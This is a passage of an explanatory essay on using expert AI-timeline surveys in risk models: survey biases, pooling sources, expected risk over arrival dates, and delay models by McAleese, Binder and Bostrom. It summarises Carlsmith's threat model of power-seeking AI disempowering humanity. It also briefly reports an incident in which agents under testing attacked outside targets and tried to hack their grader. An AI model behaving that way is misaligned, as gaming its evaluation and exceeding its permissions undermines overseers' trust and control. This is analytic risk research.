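Some surveys publish averages of the dates without fitting curves. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because the machines had to be able to do only most professions.

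The median answer for the 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean much later. The 41-year gap therefore reflects the skew of the answers and is not evidence about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, the mean HLMI answer for the 50% date was about 1,300 years, and the median was 20 years. Means that a few extreme answers can distort this much are unsuitable for risk models.

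Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and AI Impacts' 2047 differ in how they were calculated as well as in their definitions. Müller and Bostrom's date is the median of the 50% dates from respondents who gave a year, while AI Impacts averaged respondents' probabilities to get 2047. The two dates could therefore differ even if both teams had asked the same people about the same machine.

### The late tail and the missing "never"

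Every gamma curve reaches 100% eventually, so anyone who fits one assumes the event will happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is, strictly speaking, untrue, since some respondents may think HLMI will never arrive. They suspect the assumption partly explains why their curve is so steep.

Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box beside each question. For the 90% date, 28 of 170 people (16.5%) ticked it. This meant they thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never arrive, not necessarily that it was impossible. Only 4.1% ticked the box for the 50% date.

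The AI Impacts form had no "never" box. When someone typed "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues replaced it with 100,000,000 years. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was 457,000 years, which implies that fewer than one person in 200 did this. The surveys took place a decade apart and questioned different people, which could explain part of the contrast. But the AI Impacts definition is harder to meet, so more people should doubt that it ever will be. The most likely explanation is that people rarely volunteer an answer that the form doesn't offer.

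Müller and Bostrom collected the "never" answers but left them out of their averages. They had to exclude them from the mean, because "never" has no numerical value, but they could have included them in the median by counting each one as later than any year on the list. That would have pushed the 90% date beyond the published 2075 and hardly changed the 50% date.

If the fitted curve leaves out the possibility that the event never happens, a modeller can treat the curve as conditional on the event happening and multiply it by 1 − q, where q is the chance that it never does. With q = 10%, a 50% chance by 2047 becomes 45%, and a 95% chance by some distant year becomes 85.5%. The correction is modest for a decision about the next ten years but important for a model that adds up risk over a century. If the respondents had already allowed for "never" in their early probabilities, the correction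 will make those too low, and it is better to lower only the late part of the curve.

The rest of the late tail is largely extrapolation, as is the FAOL date of 2843. When people gave the chance of FAOL at fixed years, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, so the gamma formula determined how the other 90% was spread over later years. If a result depends on what happens after about 2070, the modeller should try several tails and treat the published one as an assumption.

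People who think the event has already happened also can't say so on a form that asks how many years remain. They made up more than a fifth of respondents in the Cybernews poll. If a modeller agrees with them, the cumulative curve should start above zero, which no gamma curve can do.

### Who answers

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest round, in December 2024, and received 2,052 replies (10%). After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The results, including the 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, were 21 months old when they came out, so they cannot reflect anything that happened in AI in 2025 or 2026.

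Such a low response rate would not matter if the people who replied thought like those who didn't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that the 15% who responded in the 2023 round might not be representative, because many researchers aren't worried about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people can have left in protest. She also compared groups with different response rates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as the average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

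Her defence convincingly answers the worry that alarmed researchers dominated the sample, but it doesn't show that the invitation list was representative. The latest round probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names to invite. If they share the views of their bosses, who expect faster progress than most experts do, 2042 is too late. Sarma and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about their own field. Nobody has measured either effect on the dates well enough to correct for it.

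Unequal response rates mattered in the older survey by Müller and Bostrom. They drew one of their groups from AGI conferences they had organised or hosted. In that group 65% replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek professional association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had a median of 2040, which was also the published overall median. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Weighting the groups equally would have given a later date.

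### No record to weight by

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, so a modeller cannot give more weight to experts who have been right about it before. The study of 95 older predictions mentioned earlier, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, also gives no reason to prefer experts to other people. Müller and Bostrom cite a later paper by the same two and a third author for the observation that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. If that were still true, the survey dates would reflect habit more than evidence. The AI Impacts series counts against it, because the distance to HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 round to 18 in the latest, though this doesn't show that the newer dates are accurate.

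Short-term predictions also haven't distinguished good long-term forecasters from bad ones so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's test results and still disagree about how much progress towards HLMI those results represent.

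Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default because we don't know who is right, though the experts may not be equally good. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many rough guesses are sometimes fairly accurate, but in the *FAQ* Grace still advises readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

### Combining surveys with other sources

Most modellers will want to use other sources besides a survey. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the views of people who update their predictions frequently, and compute-based models estimate how much computing power an advanced system would need and when someone could afford it. Before combining any of these, the modeller has to check that they concern the same event under the same conditions. The modeller also has to check that every number is a probability of that event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct this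 kind of mistake in a report on its expert panel. According to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*, one figure of 23% was the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who would later say that progress had been rapid, not the probability of rapid progress.

Even sources that pass these checks may rest on the same evidence. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted results on a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If experts change their AGI dates when METR publishes a new result, and a trend model extrapolates from the same results, then the panel's forecasts and the model's are not fully independent.

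Suppose a modeller starts with a 30% chance of HLMI by 2035 and finds a survey and a forecasting platform that both give 60%. Going from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, the modeller could multiply by 3.5 twice, which gives 84%. If both were based on the same test results, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer is 60%, so multiplying twice would count that evidence twice and overstate the probability by 24 percentage points.

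Averaging the two sources gives 60% either way, so it avoids this mistake, but it can still give shared evidence too much weight. Suppose three sources extrapolate the same trend and give 60%, while a fourth doesn't use the trend and gives 20%. The plain average is 50%. If we average the three related sources first and then weight that result equally with the fourth source, we get 40%. Equal weighting is itself a judgement, but the answer no longer depends on how many people published the same extrapolation.

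*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case, though it concerns the chance of catastrophe, not its date. The researchers put a question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 language models and concluded that the models probably repeated their training data, including published expert polls. Adding these 241 answers to the original survey would mostly count the survey again.

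Listing what each source relies on before pooling them helps a modeller avoid counting the same evidence twice. A platform forecaster who has read the surveys and the compute-based models has already taken them into account, so a modeller might use the platform's curve or the older sources, but shouldn't treat them all as independent. Lifland considered his computer model's results when he chose his own median, so averaging the two medians would count the model twice. The rounds of the AI Impacts survey also overlap, because the invitations link to previous results, so a modeller should use the latest round instead of averaging it with earlier ones.

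Often the overlap can't be measured. Nobody knows, for example, how much of a survey respondent's forecast of 2042 comes from a graph of computing power and how much from daily work in a laboratory. When the overlap is unknown, separate runs of the risk model are again safer than a blend with weights that nobody can defend.

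## Calculating risk across all possible arrival dates

A cumulative curve for the right event shows how likely each arrival date is. To calculate a risk, a modeller also needs the conditional risk, r(t), which is the probability of catastrophe if the event arrives at date t. Nobody can measure r(t), so the first examples below use invented figures to show how the calculation works.

### Averaging the risk over the dates

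Expected risk is a weighted average. For each period, multiply the chance that the AI system arrives in that period by the risk of catastrophe if it does, then add up the results:

expected risk = P(period 1) × r₁ + P(period 2) × r₂ + …

Take Kokotajlo's distribution from the first section, split by US presidential term. Suppose that safety research is far behind today but catches up quickly, so that arrival in the current term would carry a 40% risk, arrival in the next term 10%, and any later arrival 5%. The expected risk is then

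0.28 × 40% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.13 × 5% + 0.24 × 5% = 16.6%.

Someone who used only the median date, 2030, would report the next term's risk, 10%. That leaves out the current term, which contributes 11.2 percentage points, about two thirds of the total.

Using the median date can also overstate the risk. Suppose instead that the few companies able to build such a system today are careful, but many less careful ones will be able to later. Arrival in the current term might then carry a 5% risk and any later arrival 20%. Using the median date gives a risk of 20%, while the full calculation gives 15.8%.

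| Period | Chance of arrival | Risk if safety research catches up | Contribution | Risk if developers multiply | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 40% | 11.2 points | 5% | 1.4 points |
| Next term | 35% | 10% | 3.5 points | 20% | 7.0 points |
| The term after that | 13% | 5% | 0.65 points | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Later | 24% | 5% | 1.2 points | 20% | 4.8 points |
| Expected risk | | | 16.6% | | 15.8% |

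A four-year term is a long period for this purpose. It is unlikely that the risk would stay at 40% until January 2029 and then drop to 10% overnight. If it fell smoothly, arrivals late in the current term would carry less than 40%, and Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028. A modeller who expects the risk to change quickly should therefore use shorter periods. As the periods become very short, the sum becomes an integral,

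expected risk = ∫ f(t) r(t) dt,

where f(t) is the height of the timeline distribution at date t. The chance that the system never arrives adds nothing to the total, since a system that doesn't exist can't cause a catastrophe. The table ignores this by applying a risk to the whole of the last 24%. If 5 of those 24 points belonged to "never", the expected risk would fall by a quarter of a point in the case where safety research catches up, and by one point in the other.

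Many risk models do the same calculation by Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the sum with many random draws. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the date when the cumulative curve reaches it. With Kokotajlo's split, a number below 0.28 means arrival in the current term, a number between 0.28 and 0.63 means the next term, and so on. The computer looks up the conditional risk for that date, repeats the process thousands of times and averages the results. After 10,000 draws in the case where safety research catches up, the average is typically within about 0.15 percentage points of 16.6%.

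Sampling is unnecessary with four periods and one uncertain input. It becomes useful when a model has a dozen uncertain inputs, some of them linked to the arrival date, because writing out every combination would be impractical. More draws reduce only the sampling error. If the 40% is a bad guess, the result will still be wrong after a million draws, however precise it looks.

### When a single date gives the right answer

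The general rule behind these errors is Jensen's inequality, which compares the average risk with the risk at the average date. If r(t) is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies on or above the curve, then

E[r(T)] ≥ r(E[T]),

where E stands for the average over the timeline distribution. A risk that falls steeply and then levels off is convex. If r(t) is concave, meaning that it bends the other way, the inequality is reversed. A risk that rises quickly and then levels off is concave.

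Suppose AI will arrive in either 2 years or 10, with equal probability. The risk is 40% if it arrives in 2 years, 10% if in 6 and 5% if in 10. The average arrival date is 6 years from now, when the risk is 10%, but the average risk across the two possible dates is 22.5%. If the risk fell in a straight line from 40% to 5%, it would be 22.5% at 6 years, and using the average date would give the right answer.

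The inequality uses the mean date, which isn't finite if the event might never happen, so a modeller has to apply it only to the cases in which the event happens. No equally simple rule exists for the median, which can mislead even when the risk changes linearly with the arrival date. Suppose that arrival in 2, 4 or 30 years is equally likely, and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. The risk at the median date is 46%, but the average risk is 38%, which is also the risk at the mean date of 12 years. The median overstates the risk here because it doesn't reflect how late the latest date is.

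Using a single date does no harm if the risk is about the same on every date with a substantial probability, or if the distribution is narrow. The forecaster in the first section who was sure that the system would arrive between 2029 and 2031 could use the 10% risk for the next term. The error may also be too small to change the decision, for example if a government would fund a safeguard at any risk above 5%.

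### When the catastrophes happen

The same figures show when AI would most likely have arrived if a catastrophe occurs. By Bayes' rule,

P(period | catastrophe) = P(period) × r(period) / expected risk.

If safety research catches up, the current term accounts for 28% of the arrivals but 68% of the catastrophes. The next term accounts for 21% of the catastrophes, the one after that for 4%, and all later years for 7%. If developers multiply, the current term accounts for only 9% of the catastrophes.

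Someone who accepts the 68% may sensibly spend much of their time on what could go wrong before January 2029, even though they think it 72% likely that the system won't have arrived by then. Other people can mistake this focus for a prediction of early arrival. Ord points out that people who talk a lot about short timelines are often weighting the dates by importance as well as probability.

Confusing the risk-weighted distribution with the timeline distribution can cause a large error. Suppose a cautious adviser presents the risk-weighted dates, with 68% on the current term, as a timeline estimate. A modeller who multiplies these probabilities by the conditional risks gets an expected risk of almost 30% instead of 16.6%, because this counts the danger of early arrival twice. Shifting dates earlier "to be safe" causes a milder version of the same problem. The timeline distribution should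 contain only probabilities of arrival, with any caution applied in the conditional risks or in the decision.

### Step risk and state risk

So far the model has counted only the danger from the arrival itself. But waiting has dangers too, and a model that leaves them out will favour delay whenever r(t) falls with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs the two kinds of danger using a distinction from an earlier book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow as time passes. A state risk, such as that of a large asteroid strike or nuclear war, comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and adds up year after year.

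McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because he expects the danger to end soon after arrival. Either the system causes a catastrophe, or it has good aims and is powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes. This is a strong assumption. If many companies and governments kept building such systems for decades, each new one could fail, and AI would become a state risk as well.

If AI is a state risk, early arrival would also be dangerous because it would leave more years in which something could go wrong. With a hypothetical risk of 0.5% a year, arrival in 2030 would mean a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and arrival in 2060 an 18% chance. Part of that difference comes from stopping the count in 2100, so a modeller who treats AI as a state risk should check whether the result depends on the end date.

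### McAleese's model

McAleese asks how delaying superintelligence would change total existential risk, which is the chance, from any cause, of human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. He defines superintelligence as an AI system much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

McAleese first estimated the risk if someone had created superintelligence immediately, in 2022. He thought the risk might be 90% or higher with no alignment research (research on giving AI systems the aims we intend). Ord had put the risk from AI this century at about 10%, assuming people would make a serious effort to reduce it. People had done some alignment research by 2022, but not much, so McAleese chose 50%, between the two figures, and called it very uncertain.

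McAleese then estimates how fast further research would lower the risk. Progress might slow as researchers use up the easier ideas, or speed up as more people join the field and the AI systems available for study come to resemble the one that matters. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel and that the risk falls by a constant one percentage point a year. He notes that this is equivalent to assuming the alignment problem takes about 50 years to solve.

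He compares this with the risks that superintelligence with good aims could prevent, using estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*. Per century, these are about 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Together they total roughly 0.003% a year. A year of alignment research would reduce total risk about 300 times as much as another year of exposure to these risks would increase it.

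Other new technologies are a bigger concern. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen technologies another 1 in 30, and the remaining man-made risks 1 in 50. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 8%. McAleese treats them as step risks, which might occur before superintelligence is available to help.

He concludes from these figures that another year of waiting lowers total risk if alignment research reduces the AI risk by more than the other risks grow. With his numbers, waiting is worthwhile as long as the other risks add less than one percentage point a year. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, they add about 0.09 points a year. Ten years of delay would then reduce the AI risk from 50% to 40% and add slightly less than one point of other risk.

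McAleese's own conclusion is more hesitant. Because the 8% is close to Ord's 10% for AI, he says that accelerating superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other technologies turn out to be more dangerous than AI. But his rule depends on how quickly the AI risk falls, not on how large the two risks are. Waiting would gain nothing if the AI risk were 50% and no amount of research could reduce it, but it would make sense if the risk were only 5% and falling by a point a year.

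His hesitation about timing is more justified, because the 8% risk may not be spread evenly over time. If another technology were about to bring most of that risk within a few years, having superintelligence before then could be worth several years of alignment research.

### A more exact rule for delay

McAleese's rule slightly overstates the cost of waiting. Let r be the AI risk if superintelligence arrives now, s the amount by which a year of waiting lowers r, and b the chance that something else destroys us during that year. Without the delay, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − r. With it, we first have to survive the year and then face the lower AI risk, so the chance is (1 − b)(1 − r + s). Multiplying this out and ignoring the tiny product of b and s, the delay improves our chances if

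s > b(1 − r).

McAleese's version, s > b, lacks the extra factor, which is needed because superintelligence protects us from other dangers only if it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself. At r = 50%, half of that protection is lost, so waiting a year to reduce AI risk by one percentage point is worth it if the other risks are below about 2% a year, rather than 1%. When r is small, the two rules give nearly the same answer.

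Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already reached the more exact version. He also let the AI risk fall by a constant proportion each year instead of a constant number of points, which means that each further year of research gains less than the one before. Waiting then stops being worthwhile once the AI risk has fallen to

b / (b + λ),

where λ is the proportional rate of decline. In Binder's example, the AI risk falls by 10% of its current value each year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when the AI risk has dropped to about 1%.

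Binder points out that a government that cared more about its own survival than humanity's would choose a larger b, and so accept a larger risk. By the same formula, a government that put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year would launch at an AI risk of about 9%. A frightened government could therefore choose a date far from the best one for the world.

### How much rests on the slope

The weakest number in McAleese's model is the estimate that risk falls by one percentage point a year. The estimate of 50 years to a solution isn't independent support for it, because each number follows from the other if risk starts at 50% and falls in a straight line. McAleese also argues that uneven progress will still be linear on average. But the decision depends on how much risk would fall in the next year, and a 50-year average is a poor guide to that. Under Binder's proportional decline of 10%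 a year, risk would fall by 5 points in a year that starts at 50%, but by only half a point in a year that starts at 5%.

McAleese thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ by much more than that. He is right about the natural and environmental risks, where the slope could be 100 times too high without changing the answer. But his slope is only about 11 times the yearly risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, so an error slightly larger than the one he allows could reverse the conclusion under his rule.

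The slope could even have the wrong sign. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computer chips become so cheap and plentiful during a delay that many small groups can build superintelligence. These groups might have no safety staff, and more competitors would worsen the race. War between major powers could also make cooperation on safety harder. He discusses these possibilities separately and leaves them out of the one-point estimate, but a slope meant to measure the effect of waiting should include them.

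The sign also determines whether delay helps in the two invented cases. Suppose a policy moves 10 percentage points of probability from the current presidential term to the next. If safety research catches up, expected risk falls by 3 points, because those arrivals now carry a 10% risk instead of 40%. If developers multiply, expected risk rises by 1.5 points. This calculation assumes that a year of delay caused by a law is as useful as a year of delay caused by technical difficulty. The two could differ a lot, because a law might push the work to other countries, while technical difficulty would slow developers everywhere.

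### What an "extra year or two" would have to achieve

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the field down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used that time to advance alignment.

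His claim that two extra years would greatly reduce the risk requires a much faster fall in AI risk than the rule for delay does. Under that rule, two extra years are worth having if AI risk falls faster than the other risks grow. McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year would be enough if the other risks are as small as he thinks, but over two years it would only lower AI risk from 50% to 48%.

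If "greatly reduce" means halving the risk, a two-year delay starting from 50% would have to lower it by an average of 12.5 percentage points a year, more than twelve times McAleese's slope. A one-year delay would have to lower it by 25 points. Starting from 20%, the figures would be 5 and 10 points a year. Developers would also have to spend the time on alignment without competitors using it to overtake them. The background risk would have to cover the same outcomes as Amodei's broader "something goes seriously wrong", which includes disasters well short of extinction, so McAleese's 0.003% a year would be far too low.

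Amodei gives no figure for the slope, but he explains why he thinks it is steeper now than it used to be. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous systems to come. Today's models do show such behaviour, and researchers can learn a lot from them. This is a good argument that a year is worth more now than in 2023, which counts against McAleese's straight line, but it doesn't show that a year is worth 12 points.

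Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He was replying to Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small but rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

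Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk needs to be. If the risk halved every two years, it would fall from 50% to 25% after two years, which fits Amodei's claim about greatly reducing it. Getting it down to 1% would take about 11 years, which fits Lifland's. They could therefore agree on the slope and still disagree about how much delay is enough. But Lifland also denies that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Someone who expects such a breakthrough should assume a steeper slope than he does.

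Specific policies may delay AI progress by much less than a year. In a follow-up, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lower the risk by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at McAleese's slope, and by about 4 to 5 points at the slope needed to halve a 50% risk in two years.

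### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model, which instead estimates the launch date that would give people alive today the most remaining years of life. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well, because it would cure diseases and reverse ageing. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%.

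When waiting is possible, Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk fall by a constant proportion each year, as Binder does. With p₀ as the starting risk and λ as the rate of decline, the best delay is

t* = (1/λ) × ln[p₀(m₀ + λ) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years.

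Rearranging the formula gives the risk that remains at the best launch date,

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

This is nearly the same as Binder's expression, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. With the same 10% yearly decline, it gives about 19%, compared with Binder's 1%. The results differ because about 2.5% of Bostrom's population dies each year of other causes, while Binder counts only a 0.1% yearly chance of losing everyone.

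The results also depend on how we value future years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay under several sets of assumptions. For a starting risk of 50%, with each column adding an assumption to the one before, the delays are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Every year of life counts equally | Later years count 3% less per year | Life after a success is also twice as good | People are also averse to risk |
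|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

The best delay hardly changes from one column to the next when safety progress is fast, but when progress is slow it ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on value judgements that timeline estimates can't resolve. The slow case is not extreme, since a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% of its value a year has a slope half as steep as McAleese's.

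The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding AI up, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading fits some of the paper's results, but others favour delay, including one of nine years. His objection has more force against Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. A catastrophe would also prevent all future generations from existing, and giving them weight would favour waiting for a much lower risk. Bostrom did not analyse how to minimise existential risk, and replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that his standpoint is the correct one.

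Bostrom's most useful addition is to let the rate of safety progress change with the stage of development. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists but before its developers deploy it widely, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI is built but not yet widely deployed, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach that stage. If he is right, a year's delay could be worth far more just after AGI is built than just before.

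This plan depends on the danger starting at deployment. The danger of losing control may start as soon as the system exists inside the company, which would make the pause itself risky. Amodei describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during testing, attacked outside targets and tried to hack the system grading them. A modeller who uses Bostrom's version should therefore add a state risk for the months of the pause and compare it with the safety progress expected in that time.

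## Accounting for links between the arrival date and other inputs

The models in the previous section link the arrival date only to the conditional risk. Larger models break that risk into several inputs, any of which may depend on the date or on one another. Treating linked inputs as independent can give a badly wrong answer even if each input is accurate on its own.

### A timeline reduced to one number

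Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do by gaining power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

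| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
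| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six numbers as they were.

The timeline affects this calculation only through the 65%, and Carlsmith encourages readers with other forecasts to use their own number. Someone sure that the systems will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%.

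That answer is right for someone who accepts the other five numbers and learns only that the systems will arrive before 2070, because those numbers already average over all the arrival dates that Carlsmith thought possible in that period. But most people who enter 100% today probably do so because they expect the systems much sooner, and then the other five numbers may need to change too.

Suppose that the 65% consists of 15 points for arrival before 2035 and 50 points for later arrival, and that early arrival carries a 20% risk. For the total risk to stay at 5.1%, later arrival must carry a risk of about 4.3%. A reader who is certain of arrival before 2035 should then conclude that the risk is 20%, whereas only raising the 65% to 100% would give 7.9%.

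### Why the other premises may depend on the date

The third premise is the most obvious candidate for a link to the arrival date, because alignment research takes time. When Carlsmith explains his 40% estimate, he takes into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Someone who expects the systems by 2030 can't make that allowance.

The fourth and fifth premises depend on how well people respond to early failures. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and thinks they could lead to product recalls, laws and better safety practices. If AI capabilities escalate very quickly, for example because AI systems do more and more of the research, there will be less time for these responses. Fast escalation is different from an early arrival date, but automated AI research would probably cause both.

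Other links make later arrival more dangerous. An AI system could take control of automated factories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers, and there will probably be more automation in 2060 than in 2030. The 2070 deadline makes late arrival look safer, since a system that arrives in 2068 has only two years to cause a catastrophe that would count. Carlsmith notes that later end dates would raise his figures.

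The arrival date is also linked to the kind of AI that arrives. Systems that arrive by 2030 will almost certainly come from methods similar to today's machine learning, in which developers select for good measured behaviour but don't directly control the system's objectives. Systems that arrive in 2065 might come from a different method, and could be easier or harder to control. Here the method affects both the date and the danger, so the date itself does not cause the danger. A law that delayed the same systems by five years would give safety researchers more time, but would not necessarily change the method.

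### A race between catastrophe and alignment

A health economist added dates to Carlsmith's argument about AI risk. Multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives the chance that AI gets through every stage on the way to catastrophe. The economist argued that we should instead ask whether AI gets through them before researchers solve alignment or another disaster destroys civilisation, since after either event out-of-control AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

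His numbers came mainly from his 2022 survey of 42 readers of a blog and two online forums. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how he asked the question, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that uses only the medians therefore always has alignment solved three to six years after the catastrophe.

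The economist ran a simulation instead. In it, AI passes through stages like Carlsmith's, each with a fixed probability of success and a duration drawn from the survey answers. The simulation also draws a date for solving alignment and dates for unrelated disasters based on published estimates. Whichever comes first decides the outcome, and the process is repeated thousands of times. In every run, someone invents the AI before 2070. The economist kept the probabilities fixed so that any change in the result had to come from the dates.

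The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that probability shifted to other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, so the chance of a good future rose by less than 3.1 percentage points.

He then fixed the date on which AI is invented and found that the risk was roughly half as high for 2070 as for 2024. He calculated that each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future, a tenth of the rate that McAleese assumed in the model of delay described earlier, though he doubted that his own model was sophisticated enough to support this figure. He also tried a version in which researchers could avert the danger by inventing a reliable test for misaligned systems, even without fully solving alignment. The risk fell considerably further, but he called this work exploratory.

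The survey is too small and informal for any of these percentages to be a reliable estimate of the real risk. A more basic weakness is that, in the main version, researchers solve alignment in a single step, after which the risk is zero. In reality, they might make partial progress, or find a method that some developers refuse to use. Carlsmith points out that a safe method may cost money or reduce a system's capabilities, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A solution could therefore exist years before everyone uses it.

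The simulation may also double-count the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. A respondent who expected them to do so would already have given low probabilities to the later stages of the catastrophe. If alignment is then also solved in time in some of the simulation's runs, the risk is lowered a second time. The economist tried to avoid this by separating the chance that alignment is trivially easy from the time needed to solve it if it is hard, but respondents may not have made that distinction.

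### Whether the two dates move together

The economist says the computer picks each date at random from the survey answers. If so, a single run can combine one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe, even if no respondent holds both views.

A small example shows how much these links can matter. Suppose one expert expects fast progress in AI, with a catastrophe in 2035 and a solution to alignment in 2040. Another expects slow progress, with a catastrophe in 2065 and a solution in 2070. Both think alignment will be solved five years too late.

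| How the dates combine | Possible pairs (catastrophe, alignment) | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Both early or both late | 2035 and 2040; 2065 and 2070 | 0% |
| Independently | The two pairs above; 2035 and 2070; 2065 and 2040 | 25% |
| One early and the other late | 2035 and 2070; 2065 and 2040 | 50% |

Drawing the dates independently creates a 25% chance of rescue that neither expert believes in. That chance would lower a 9.8% risk to about 7.4%, and this drop is most of the fall the economist found.

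This effect explains only part of his result, because about 20% of his respondents themselves put alignment before catastrophe. If we keep each person's two dates together and assume everyone gives catastrophe the same probability, the risk falls from 9.8% to 7.8%. This is only a rough check, since it leaves out the other disasters and each person's uncertainty about their own dates. It suggests allowing for the order of events lowers the estimate, but perhaps by less than a third.

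Nobody knows how strongly the date of catastrophe is correlated with the date alignment is solved. AI systems that speed up research could bring both dates forward, which would produce a positive correlation. If companies compete by moving researchers and computing power from safety to capabilities, catastrophe could come earlier and alignment later, which would produce a negative correlation.

### Combining probabilities from different people

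In a companion essay, the economist applied the same random mixing to the probabilities. The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined why we see no alien civilisations. For each stage of the argument, the computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half the results were below 3%. The economist's headline estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was 1.6%.

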